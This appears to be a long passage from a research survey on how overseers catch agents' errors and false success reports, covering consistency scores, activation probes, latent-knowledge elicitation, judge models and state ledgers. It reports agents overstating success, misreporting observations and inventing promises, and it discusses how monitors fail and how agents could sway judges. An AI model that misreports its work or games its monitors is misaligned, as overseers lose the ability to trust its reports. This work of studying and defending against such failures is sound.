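Repeated runs don't require the overseer to know which fact to ask about. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* measures how far two runs from the same point drift apart. A language model compares the two runs' actions at each step. The distance $d$ is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The score is the expected total, with later steps counting for less:

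$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, two runs whose only differences are contradictions at the third and fourth steps get a score of 0.81 + 0.73, or 1.54. Because fresh runs take a lot of computation, the researchers trained a small network to estimate the score from the conversation so far. They also used the score as a training reward, which made agents' progress more uniform across runs in seven of eight settings and improved their final progress in all eight.

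This score doesn't depend on whether the agent is right. The researchers note that an agent can fail the same way every time, and such an agent would get a perfect score.

Agreement between runs is still useful evidence. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 simulated office tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. He compared the sequences of tool names in different runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, "look up, cancel, refund" and "look up, refund" differ by one deletion out of three steps, so their similarity is 0.67. When a model's runs on a task had an average similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower.

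Part of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, since an easy task tends to have one obvious solution that the agent finds on every run. The measure also leaves out what the agent passes to each tool. In Yagubyan's tasks, differences in those details didn't predict failure, probably because most were harmless variations in search terms or date formats. But a refund amount is also one of those details, so two runs that send 300 and 412 dollars can have identical sequences of tool names.

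Repeated runs can't reveal an error in the history they share. Suppose the wrapper has falsely reported "refunded: 412.00", and an overseer starts 11 runs from that point. All 11 agents will probably tell the passenger that she has her money, because they have all read the same false line.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of refund records are wrong and an agent misreads a record 5% of the time, independently in each run. A yes-or-no answer from one run is then wrong about 7.7% of the time. Taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to 3.7% with three runs and 3.0% with 11. More runs can't lower it below 3%, because repetition corrects misreadings but not wrong records.

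The same problem arises when the error is the agent's own. In the fifth section, an agent saw the wrong date on a bill at step 124, and by step 165 it had ticked the bill off its list. All runs that start after step 165 begin with the bill already ticked off, but some that start just after step 124 might correct the date because the warning is still recent. To find such an error, an overseer has to restart from before it, without knowing where it is. They also need a copy of the environment, or each new run might pay the bill again.

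### Activation probes after an earlier mistake

An activation probe could in principle detect a mistake that the agent's words don't show. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, the classifiers described in the third section, to recognise when Llama-2-7B agents were going wrong in two text simulations. To label a step, they let the agent continue from it many times and scored how well it did. The probes separated successful from failing steps with high accuracy.

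These labels describe an agent's chance of success, not its beliefs. In one of Kaur and colleagues' examples, an agent looking for toilet paper invented a drawer that didn't exist. A probe might flag this step because the search is going badly, without detecting anything about the drawer.

Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested in *PAIR* how such probes perform when the history already contains a mistake. They took records of agents using tools from two collections, GTA and ToolBench, and made two versions of each record. One version kept the original history. In the other, GPT-4o-mini had rewritten one earlier turn to contain a plausible error, such as a misread result, a badly chosen tool or an outdated value. The final step was identical in both versions, so any difference in a probe's performance had to come from the history.

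The researchers trained two kinds of probe on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using clean histories. *Hidden-state probes* use the numbers the model computes for the tokens of the current step. *Attention probes* use only a few statistics about how each attention head distributes its attention, such as the share that goes to earlier turns. Hidden-state probes did better on clean histories but lost much more accuracy when the history contained a mistake.

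To find out why, the researchers built cases in which the step that fits the agent's history is wrong and the correct step contradicts it. In the airline example, the agent might have written in its notes that the gift-card refund is complete, although the tool's reply shows a hold. It would repeat the error if it then told the passenger that everything is done, but it could correct course by looking up the gift card again. In cases like these, the hidden-state probes had an AUROC at or below 0.5, so they tended to rank steps that continued an error at least as high as steps that repaired it. The attention probes scored well above chance.

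Kim and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode whether a step is coherent with the text so far. This is plausible, because a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, whether or not the text is true. But the paper describes the test cases inconsistently. According to the main text, the wrong steps and the repairs both followed a history with a mistake, but according to the appendix, only the repairs did. If the appendix is correct, a probe that gives lower scores to any step after a mistake would also rank the repairs last, so the result would be weaker evidence that the probes track coherence.

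Another result supports their interpretation. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes were about 85–90% accurate when the mistake was in the previous turn, but only 60–68% accurate when it was seven or more turns back. The attention probes' accuracy declined more slowly. Perhaps each sensible-looking step that builds on the mistake makes the whole history more coherent.

PAIR combines the two signals. A hidden-state probe first scores how well the step fits the history, and a second classifier adjusts this score using the attention statistics. On ToolBench, the combination had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a basic hidden-state probe. It worked nearly as well on kinds of error that the researchers left out of the second classifier's training.

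The researchers built PAIR to reward good steps during training, where a misleading probe can do harm. On GTA, agents trained with a basic hidden-state probe succeeded on 14% of tasks, compared with 19% for agents rewarded only for the final result and 25% for agents trained with PAIR. Results varied by about five percentage points between training runs, so the gap between 14% and 19% could be chance. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and from mistakes that another model wrote.

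### When nothing looks wrong

The weakness of hidden-state probes matters most when an error leaves no visible sign. If a tool returns an error message, the overseer can search for it and doesn't need a probe. A probe would be most useful when every step looks normal, but in that case a wrong history is also coherent, and a probe that responds to coherence will rate the next step highly. An overseer who tested the probe only on runs without errors would have no reason to doubt the score.

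Attention probes solve only part of this problem. Kim and colleagues changed one of the agent's turns but not the tools' replies, so the model could still find evidence of the mistake in its context. The overlooked hold on the gift card is one such case.

Activation probes, however, can't reveal that the wrapper's "refunded: 412.00" is false. The transcript would be the same whether or not the gift card received its 112 dollars. The model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it reads, so they would also be the same, and every probe would give the same score. A probe could at best reflect how often such replies are wrong in general. To find out whether the gift card received the money, someone has to get information from outside the transcript.

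A probe can also score well by detecting something that is easy to see in the text. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied probes that detect when a model lacks the information to answer a question. Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. Probes trained on conversations worked, but no better than a classifier that read only the user's messages. An overseer considering a probe should first check whether a simple text classifier does as well.

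*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports that a probe applied at every token of a model's reasoning predicts its later behaviour better than a single reading does. For an agent, a sudden change in the probe's score might show where a belief changed, though the same limit applies if the transcript is wrong.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An agent may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the truth, but its answer can also be wrong when the model's computation contains the truth. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. To predict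 that video correctly, the model has to take the tampering into account, but people watching the video can't see the tampering.

Overseers could add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They could train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

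The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers in every situation that people understand, so training doesn't favor the honest one. They differ only when the evidence would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it reproduces those mistakes. Adding more cameras makes tampering harder, but the researchers did not want to rely on this against an AI that searches for plans people can't follow.

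Training an agent on reviewers' ratings of its reports raises the same problem. A reviewer who has seen "refunded: 412.00" will approve a report that the passenger has her money. An agent can earn that approval by reporting what it has worked out about the refund or by predicting what the reviewer will believe. The two methods produce different reports if, for instance, the agent has noticed that this wrapper reports success even when the gift-card service is down.

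In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on this problem by the end of 2022, but it is still open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) interprets earlier experiments as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably, but an overseer can't tell from this which answers to believe.

### Reading facts from activations

*Propositional probes* are meant to read whole statements from a model's activations, bypassing its answers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested them on Tulu-2-13b in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using short texts about two people. The probes should recover who has which job from a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist."

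The method first uses simple probes to identify any name, country, job or food that each token represents. This produces a list such as Greg, nurse, Laura and physicist, without showing which belong together. To match them, the method relies on an earlier finding that activations also contain a *binding vector*, a component that links a name to its attributes. For each attribute, the method picks the name whose binding vector fits it best.

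To find these vectors, the researchers took a text about two people and removed the links between names and countries, so that the model could only guess between two countries when asked where one person lived. They then made small changes to the activations for a name and a country and measured which pairs of changes made the right answer more likely. The model uses the directions of those changes to link a name to a country.

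The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, with scores within 10% of those from asking the model. They also tested cases where the model's answers departed from the text because of malicious instructions in the prompt, a backdoor planted in training, or gender stereotypes. In all three cases, the statements decoded by the probes stayed closer to the text than the model's answers did. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can represent a fact correctly and still answer wrongly.

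However, nothing changes in the world these texts describe, and Feng and colleagues leave changing states to later work. In an agent's transcript, a refund may first be "pending" and later "complete". A probe that reads each statement where it appears could link both words to the same refund, but another step would be needed to work out which one is current. Probing the final token may not help, since Tang and colleagues found no complete representation of the boxes there, even in a model with 70 billion parameters.

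To test whether a method can elicit hidden knowledge, researchers need models that are known to have some. *MechELK* (2026) uses "quirky" models, trained to give wrong answers while keeping their knowledge of the right ones. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues warn that if a test model reveals its knowledge after a few prompts, a method's success on it is weak evidence that the method will work on more capable models.

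All these test models know the right answer by design. An agent that never noticed the hold on the gift card doesn't know the right answer, so it can't reveal it. A method that works perfectly on the test models would correctly find this agent sincere, but the passenger would still be missing 112 dollars.

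## Can a second model catch a false report by reading the record?

Few overseers have time to read a 200-step transcript, but they can give it to a second model, called a judge, and ask whether the agent's report is true. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well judges work. In one, the best of five judges was little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. In the other, a judge found 87% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports and raised few false alarms. The studies gave their judges different questions and used models of different generations.

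### Judging whether a task succeeded

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) draws on 9,876 runs by eight families of models from the public leaderboard of τ²-Bench, the source of our airline's rules. The benchmark's software had marked 1,730 of these runs as failures because their final state didn't match the goal. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" or "all set", and as an honest failure if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Runs with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

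False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks, 48% in the retail tasks and 3% in telephone support. In telephone support, the simulated customer can also check the phone, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the data include only one such domain, with 15 false successes. The phrases may also suit the retail and airline tasks better, since several are about refunds, orders or reservations.

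The phrases show what an agent claimed, but not whether the claim was false. If an agent cancels a booking that the rules protect and writes "Your booking has been cancelled", the benchmark fails the run, and the phrase means it is counted as a false success even though the sentence is true. Human reviewers' labels matched the phrase-based ones in 91.5% of the 200 runs they labelled. But the reviewers were also classifying how the agent closed the conversation, so they may not have separated out true statements like this one.

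Advani then showed about 300 runs to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and asked each whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 0.5. Advani tried five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, and no judge scored above 0.65.

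Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included, so the agent's confident ending may have misled it. Three of the judges also rated runs with completion phrases as much more likely to be complete than runs with admissions of failure. This is partly reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure. But Sonnet still scored only 0.63 when Advani gave the judges the benchmark's own list of expected actions, which should have helped them do better.

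*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar result on the original τ-bench. The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, called 99% of runs failures, and its probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif point out that success depends on the final database, and that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one.

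Some of the low scores may also come from errors in the benchmarks, because a judge that correctly calls a run complete loses marks if the benchmark wrongly failed that run. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs on four benchmarks, including τ²-Bench's retail tasks, and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that faulty and ambiguous airline tasks in τ-bench made agents look much less reliable than they were.

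### What the text classifiers learned

Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and word pairs and learn which ones go with false success. On tasks they had not seen in training, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 from the closing messages alone and took about a millisecond per run. On AppWorld, a test with simulated everyday apps, a classifier that read the sequence of the agent's calls reached 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

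The AppWorld result is weak evidence on whether a second model can catch false reports. It covers 1,879 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o and older models. Each agent ended its run by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, and in 1,425 of the runs (75.8%) it wrote "success". The classifier therefore learned to tell these runs from the ones in which the agent admitted failure, which an overseer can do perfectly by reading the field. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would score 0.5, because it would rate them all the same. The judges also saw only the names of the calls, not their contents or the replies.

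On τ²-Bench, the classifiers did have to tell false successes from real ones, but the domain of each run may have made this easier. Telephone support accounted for 44% of the real successes and only 2% of the false ones. If the test mixed the three domains in these proportions, a rule that flagged every airline and retail run would score about 0.71 without using any other information. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, and vice versa, the best one averaged about 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, its score rose to 0.83.

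The classifiers also depend on how agents write. In a small test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to sound like confident reports of success. By the study's definition, all 50 runs became false successes, but the classifier flagged only 10. An agent trained to avoid such a classifier could keep making false claims and change only its wording. Even without such training, the way agents write changes between generations of models. A classifier trained on agents from 2024 scored 0.73 on newer ones.

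Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs people should review. If overseers reviewed the 10% of runs with the highest scores, they would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The study's corresponding figure for the best judge is 13%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the published rates imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At the 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would find only about 22% of the false successes.

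### Checking what coding agents claim

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, they first sorted 339 claims into four categories. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had admitted the problem. A claim can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

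| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done", but had sent its changes to a different place from the one requested |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending items when its own listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without having isolated the cause |
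| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a set of merged changes contained a fix that it had written over an hour after the merge |

After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures don't include the time users spent reading and checking the agent's work between messages, or the effects of claims that nobody challenged.

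The researchers then sampled 435 other reports and compared their claims with the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and more than one in 100. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so some of these claims may have been true. For instance, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and then assured the user that it would start normally. The test didn't support that assurance, whatever happened next. (In this case, the plugin hung.)

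Yang and colleagues used what they had learned to build FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report and the transcript up to that point, picks out the claims it can check and compares each with the record. Its instructions draw on the four categories, and it gives a reason and evidence for each judgment. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

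| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the first two measures into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over unfaithful and faithful claims. For every 100 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector missed 13 and raised about 9 false alarms, while the plain prompt missed 40 and raised about 16. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll". FaithDetector detected that the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button, but the plain prompt did not.

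The test was partly independent of the detector's development. The researchers excluded the sessions used to develop the detector and related sessions, and they matched its alarms to the claims with the labels hidden. But the same team wrote the categories, the labelling rules and the detector's instructions. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is weaker than two people labelling them separately. The researchers acknowledge that the labels and the matching "may share errors with the detector".

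The score also leaves out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the record, which may be the hardest ones, and it counts only alarms about claims the researchers had listed. A more detailed plain prompt might have closed some of the gap, since the one they used was a single sentence. The results are therefore good evidence that a recent model can apply this team's standard to this kind of record, but weaker evidence that it would find 87% of all unfaithful claims in another company's reports.

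### Two different questions

The transcript determines the right answer in Yang and colleagues' test, so a careful reader can in principle get every case right. Advani's test takes the right answer from a database that the judge can't open. The same run can have opposite right answers in the two tests, as three versions of the airline example show.

| What happened | Does the transcript support the report? | Did the airline's records reach the goal? |
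|---|---|---|
| The refund tool falsely returned "refunded: 412.00", and the agent repeated it | Yes | No |
| The agent broke the rules by cancelling a booking and said that it had cancelled it | Yes | No |
| The agent refunded all 412 dollars and invented a call to the gift-card company | No | Yes |

A narrow question about a claim also directs the judge to the relevant part of the record. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached. A judge that had to check for the attachment found none in the tool call. Smyth and colleagues' judge likewise only had to compare each report with a ready-made list of unread files.

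The difference in questions doesn't explain everything, because the list of expected actions should have helped Advani's judges more than it did. Those judges were also older models, and GPT-6 Astra did fairly well on the coding reports even with the plain prompt. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same recent model on both tasks.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separated the effect of what a judge sees from the effect of the task it is given. In a simulated support desk, a script handled every case correctly, and software then inserted one fault at a time. Some faults changed only the agent's steps, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, while others changed the reply, for instance by adding an invented promise.

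A model with 14 billion parameters, given the full transcript and told to check each step, caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 correct runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the reply ended by saying the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the transcript mentioned. The model confirmed that each step followed the procedure and passed the run with 92% confidence.

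When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, it missed most of the invented promises and some of the faulty steps. The judge was one small model from 2024, tested on a simple task. It was much less reliable on runs by a real agent, where it flagged only 6 of the 13 that software had identified as faulty. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that a judge told to review an agent's work has also compared the final message with the record.

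### Making the judge cite its evidence

A judge can also make unsupported claims, for example by writing that it checked a balance that appears nowhere in the record. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a judge called Sauron that has to back up each finding. It starts from a list of requirements for the task and can access both the transcript and the final state of the environment.

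1. An investigating model searches both sources with short queries and proposes findings. Each one must give the exact location of its evidence, such as a numbered event in the transcript, a field in a database or a cell in a spreadsheet.
2. Software fetches the passage from that location. If the finding is an exact value, the software compares the two directly. Otherwise, a separate model call sees only the finding and the passage, and decides whether the passage supports it.
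3. The investigator proposes a verdict on each requirement. A final check accepts the verdict only if confirmed findings support it, and the system saves those findings with the verdict.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to track a month's spending and update a report, and the agent replies that it has done so. Sauron finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the agent retrieved. A person can open both locations and see the mismatch without reading the rest of the run. If the investigator proposes that the agent emailed the report but cites a source that doesn't exist, the system rejects the finding.

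The researchers tested Sauron on 2,586 requirements that people had already judged, taken from 100 runs of a personal assistant. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron identified unmet requirements with an F1 of 0.96 and cost about three dollars per run. Gandalf, a judge that inspects the final state but not the transcript, scored 0.92. A judge that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65.

On a smaller set of requirements, removing the transcript lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15. Switching off the checks on its findings lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut Sauron's cost by 40%. Access to the right evidence therefore mattered more for accuracy than the checks did. But without the checks, a person reading a verdict would have less reason to trust its citations.

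Citing the exact error is harder when the judge has only a transcript. On TRAIL, a collection of real agent errors without any final state, Sauron found 73% of the error locations that people had marked in general-assistant tasks and 43% of those in coding tasks. It got both the location and the type right for 44% and 10%, respectively. These results were still better than the other judges'.

A genuine citation can also mislead. The agent writes much of the transcript, and Sanayei and colleagues warn that text written to sway the judge could still do so. They have not tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it. All the personal-assistant runs came from one agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8.

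### What no tool returned

Mohammadi gives a simple argument for the limit on any judge. Let $V(\tau)$ be everything the judge sees of a run $\tau$, and let $\tau_0$ be the same run without the fault. If the fault changes nothing that the judge sees, the judge is equally likely to flag either run:

$$V(\tau) = V(\tau_0) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{flag} \mid \tau) = P(\text{flag} \mid \tau_0)$$

A judge's detection rate alone doesn't show whether it can tell faulty runs from correct ones. In Mohammadi's test, one judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. In each category of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the same runs just as often without the fault. Overseers who test a judge therefore need to run it on matching correct runs as well.

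Like the activation probes in the previous section, a judge that reads the whole transcript cannot tell from it alone that the wrapper's "refunded: 412.00" is false, whatever the judge's prompt or size. FaithDetector would rightly classify the agent's report as faithful, and a judge like Sauron could cite the line that supports it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured failures of this kind in 15 real services and reports that they are not rare. If 30 of 100 false reports were based on such replies, even a perfect judge could identify only the other 70 from the transcripts.

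Letting the judge see the final state removes this limit for the facts the state contains, but the judge still has to compare the agent's report with that state. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in personal-assistant runs and compared each faulty run with a correct one. For each judge, the table shows the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of correct runs it flagged. In a silent write failure, the agent's action doesn't change the state. In a state mismatch, the agent's claims conflict with the state.

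| Judge | What it could inspect | Silent write failure | State mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Reply and transcript | −0.20 | −0.94 |
| Gandalf, with the transcript added | Reply, transcript and final state | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Archipelago | Reply and changes in the state | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Sauron | Reply, transcript and final state | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A negative score means the judge flagged correct runs more often than faulty ones. Gandalf could inspect the same sources as Sauron but did far worse, so access to the state isn't enough. Each score comes from 49 pairs of runs, and the team that built Sauron also designed the faults.

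When a requirement is exact, a program can make the comparison instead. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 computer tasks, while a program that read the application's state agreed on 113. Someone has to write such a program for each kind of task, and the program can't assess whether a technical explanation is sound.

A judge that has only the transcript can still distinguish claims confirmed by a later lookup from claims that rest on a single success message. In the airline example, it could flag that the agent never looked up the gift card after calling the refund tool. The judge can't determine from the transcript whether the passenger got her 112 dollars, but the flag would show the overseer to check the gift card first.

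## Does a state record kept outside the model help?

A transcript lists events in order, so readers have to work out the current state for themselves. Many developers therefore give the agent a separate record of the current state in its prompt at every step. Overseers can read this record too, but how much they should trust it depends on who writes it. The table shows what such records might contain for the airline passenger whose gift-card refund is on hold.

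| Who writes the record | Possible entry | How a false entry gets in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in prose | "Cancelled the booking and refunded the customer" | The agent misreads a result or leaves out a detail |
| The agent, in a fixed format | Credit card: done. Gift card: done | The agent misreads a result |
| Software, from tool results | Credit card: 300 dollars refunded. Gift card: on hold | A tool returns something false, or the entry goes out of date |

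A fixed format gives the gift card its own line, which makes it harder for the agent to forget the card, but the agent can still fill in that line wrongly. The last row shows a *ledger*, a structured record that fixed rules update outside the model.

### LedgerAgent

Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, built a ledger for customer-service agents. They tested it on τ²-Bench and on a telehealth task set from another benchmark. It works as follows:

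1. For each kind of business, a developer gives every type of record a fixed address, called a typed path. A booking with the code SI5UKW goes to "reservations.SI5UKW", for example.
2. When the agent looks something up, software stores the returned record at its address. This takes no extra call to a language model.
3. When the agent changes something, the software does not update the stored record from the tool's reply. The ledger shows the new state only after the agent has looked the record up again. Failed calls don't update it either.
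4. Before each step, the software adds the whole ledger to the prompt, next to the ordinary conversation history.
5. When the agent proposes a change, a gate compares it with rules that the developer has written as code. The gate lets the change through, sends it back with a reason, or refuses it.

The third rule would keep our wrapper's false "refunded: 412.00" out of the ledger, because that reply came from a tool that changes something. But the false figure would still be in the conversation, and the agent could repeat it. The figure would also enter the ledger if the agent looked up the refund through the same faulty wrapper.

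In one test conversation, a customer wanted to return a tablet and get $989.70 back on a Mastercard. The agent agreed and called the refund tool. But the ledger showed that the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The gate sent the call back, the agent explained the rule, and the customer accepted a refund to the gift card. After the second call went through, the agent reported that it had processed the return, but the published trace shows no lookup between that call and the report. So LedgerAgent keeps unconfirmed changes out of the ledger but doesn't stop an agent from reporting them.

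The researchers ran every task four times. The next table averages the published results for Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5.

| Domain | Tasks | Successful runs, without → with LedgerAgent | Tasks passed all four times, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 50.7% → 65.3% | 19.3% → 32.5% |
| Telehealth | 20 | 17.9% → 27.1% | 10.3% → 13.6% |
| Airline | 50 | 65.7% → 71.0% | 40.0% → 49.3% |
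| Telecom | 114 | 84.3% → 75.7% | 58.8% → 61.7% |

In separate tests on the airline and retail tasks, the share of successful runs rose by 12.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 15.5 for GPT-5.2. The telehealth tasks had no gate, so the gain there came from the ledger alone, but 20 tasks is a small sample. In the other domains, the agents had both the ledger and the gate, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

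Among failed runs with LedgerAgent, 70.3% lacked a required action and 20.4% made the right call with wrong details. A gate that blocks wrong changes can't make the agent take a required action.

### The fall in telecom

In telecom, where the customer can also change the state, the share of successful runs fell for all three models, from 90.8% to 76.5% for Kimi K2.5, from 80.3% to 75.9% for GLM-5 and from 81.8% to 74.8% for MiniMax M2.5. Uddin and colleagues do not explain the fall, but they report that missed actions caused 98.7% of the telecom failures. Typically, the agent didn't call a tool that grants a permission or didn't transfer the customer when it should have. They also call telecom especially sensitive to state drift, but present that as a reason why a ledger helps.

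One possible cause is that the ledger keeps the value from the last lookup. If the agent reads that airplane mode is off and the customer then switches it on, the ledger still lists it as off, under a heading that makes it look current. The gate may also have stopped some changes that the task required.

With LedgerAgent, GLM-5 failed more telecom runs overall but passed more tasks all four times (62.3%, up from 50.9%), so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. MiniMax M2.5 shows the same pattern. This is weak evidence that the failures have a fixed cause, such as a rule that doesn't fit a particular task, rather than being random lapses. Testing the ledger and the gate separately would help settle the question.

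### Showing the state, giving instructions and enforcing them

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested how much the form of the record matters by varying how the state reached the agent while keeping the model and task fixed. In each episode, a user gives the agent a plan for buying equipment in which some steps depend on others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one halfway through, and sometimes mentions a step that is already finished. The agent must do each step once, unless the user explicitly orders a repeat.

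To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message. Software can therefore score every episode by exact matching, and a single mistake fails the episode. The table shows success rates for ten-step plans, each measured over 128 episodes.

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
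| The transcript only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| The transcript and a correct checklist of every step | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| The transcript and an instruction for the current request | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| The same instruction, and a gate that refuses wrong bookings | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The checklist came from the test software and was always right, whereas the instructions and the gate relied on a state record that could be wrong because models had produced it. The agent's own model had extracted the steps and their order from the user's plan, and one more model call per request identified which step the user meant. The instructions still clearly beat the checklist when the models did not reason before each reply.

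The 0.98 score is weak evidence of what the agent believes, because a script that keeps track of nothing and tries to book a step at every request scores 0.99 behind the same gate. An overseer who sees an agent succeed behind such a gate therefore can't conclude that the agent knows the state of the project.

### Reading DONE and doing it again

In one episode, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user mentioned the insurance again under a new work-order number but didn't ask the agent to repeat the step. The agent correctly replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but then booked it a second time.

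Zhang and colleagues went back to 248 such moments in episodes where Qwen3-235B had only the transcript. They changed one thing at a time and sampled new replies.

| What they changed | Replies that repeated the finished step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Added the correct checklist | 10% |
| Added an instruction not to redo the step | 1% |
| Rewrote the agent's earlier booking line as prose | 36% |
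| Deleted the agent's earlier reply | 79% |

The model apparently relied on its own earlier booking line to tell whether a step was finished. When it always chose its most likely reply, it repeated a finished step 52 times. In 42 of those replies, it named the step, confirmed that the prerequisites were complete, and booked it again without mentioning that it was already done.

In 58 of 103 repeats, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B first wrote that the step was done and that it would make no new booking, then wrote the booking line anyway. The line may have been a reference to the earlier work. When a step required a real tool call instead of a line of text, the model repeated finished steps only 2% of the time.

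The main scores count a booking line as a repeat even when it appears inside a refusal. A more lenient score ignores those lines, which raises Qwen3-235B's results without reasoning to 0.50 with the transcript, 0.79 with the checklist and 0.90 with instructions, while enforcement stays at 0.98. The order is the same, but the checklist looks much better. In a test with real tool calls, the scores were 0.34 with the transcript, 0.62 with the checklist, 0.96 with instructions and 0.98 with enforcement. The enforcement gate refused nothing in that test, so its score is a second measurement of the instructions.

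In another version, the agent kept its own status list, marking each step as done, cancelled or still to do. Software showed it the list at every turn without checking the entries. The agent scored higher with this unverified list than with the correct checklist, by 0.70 to 0.55 on ten-step plans and by 0.79 to 0.59 on a set of fifteen-step plans. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status down influences a model's behaviour more than reading one does. But under the lenient score the results were nearly equal, at 0.81 to 0.79 and 0.80 to 0.77.

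In 44 of the 46 times the agent repeated a step, its own list already marked that step as done. An overseer who reads a correct status list therefore can't be sure that the agent's next action will be consistent with it.

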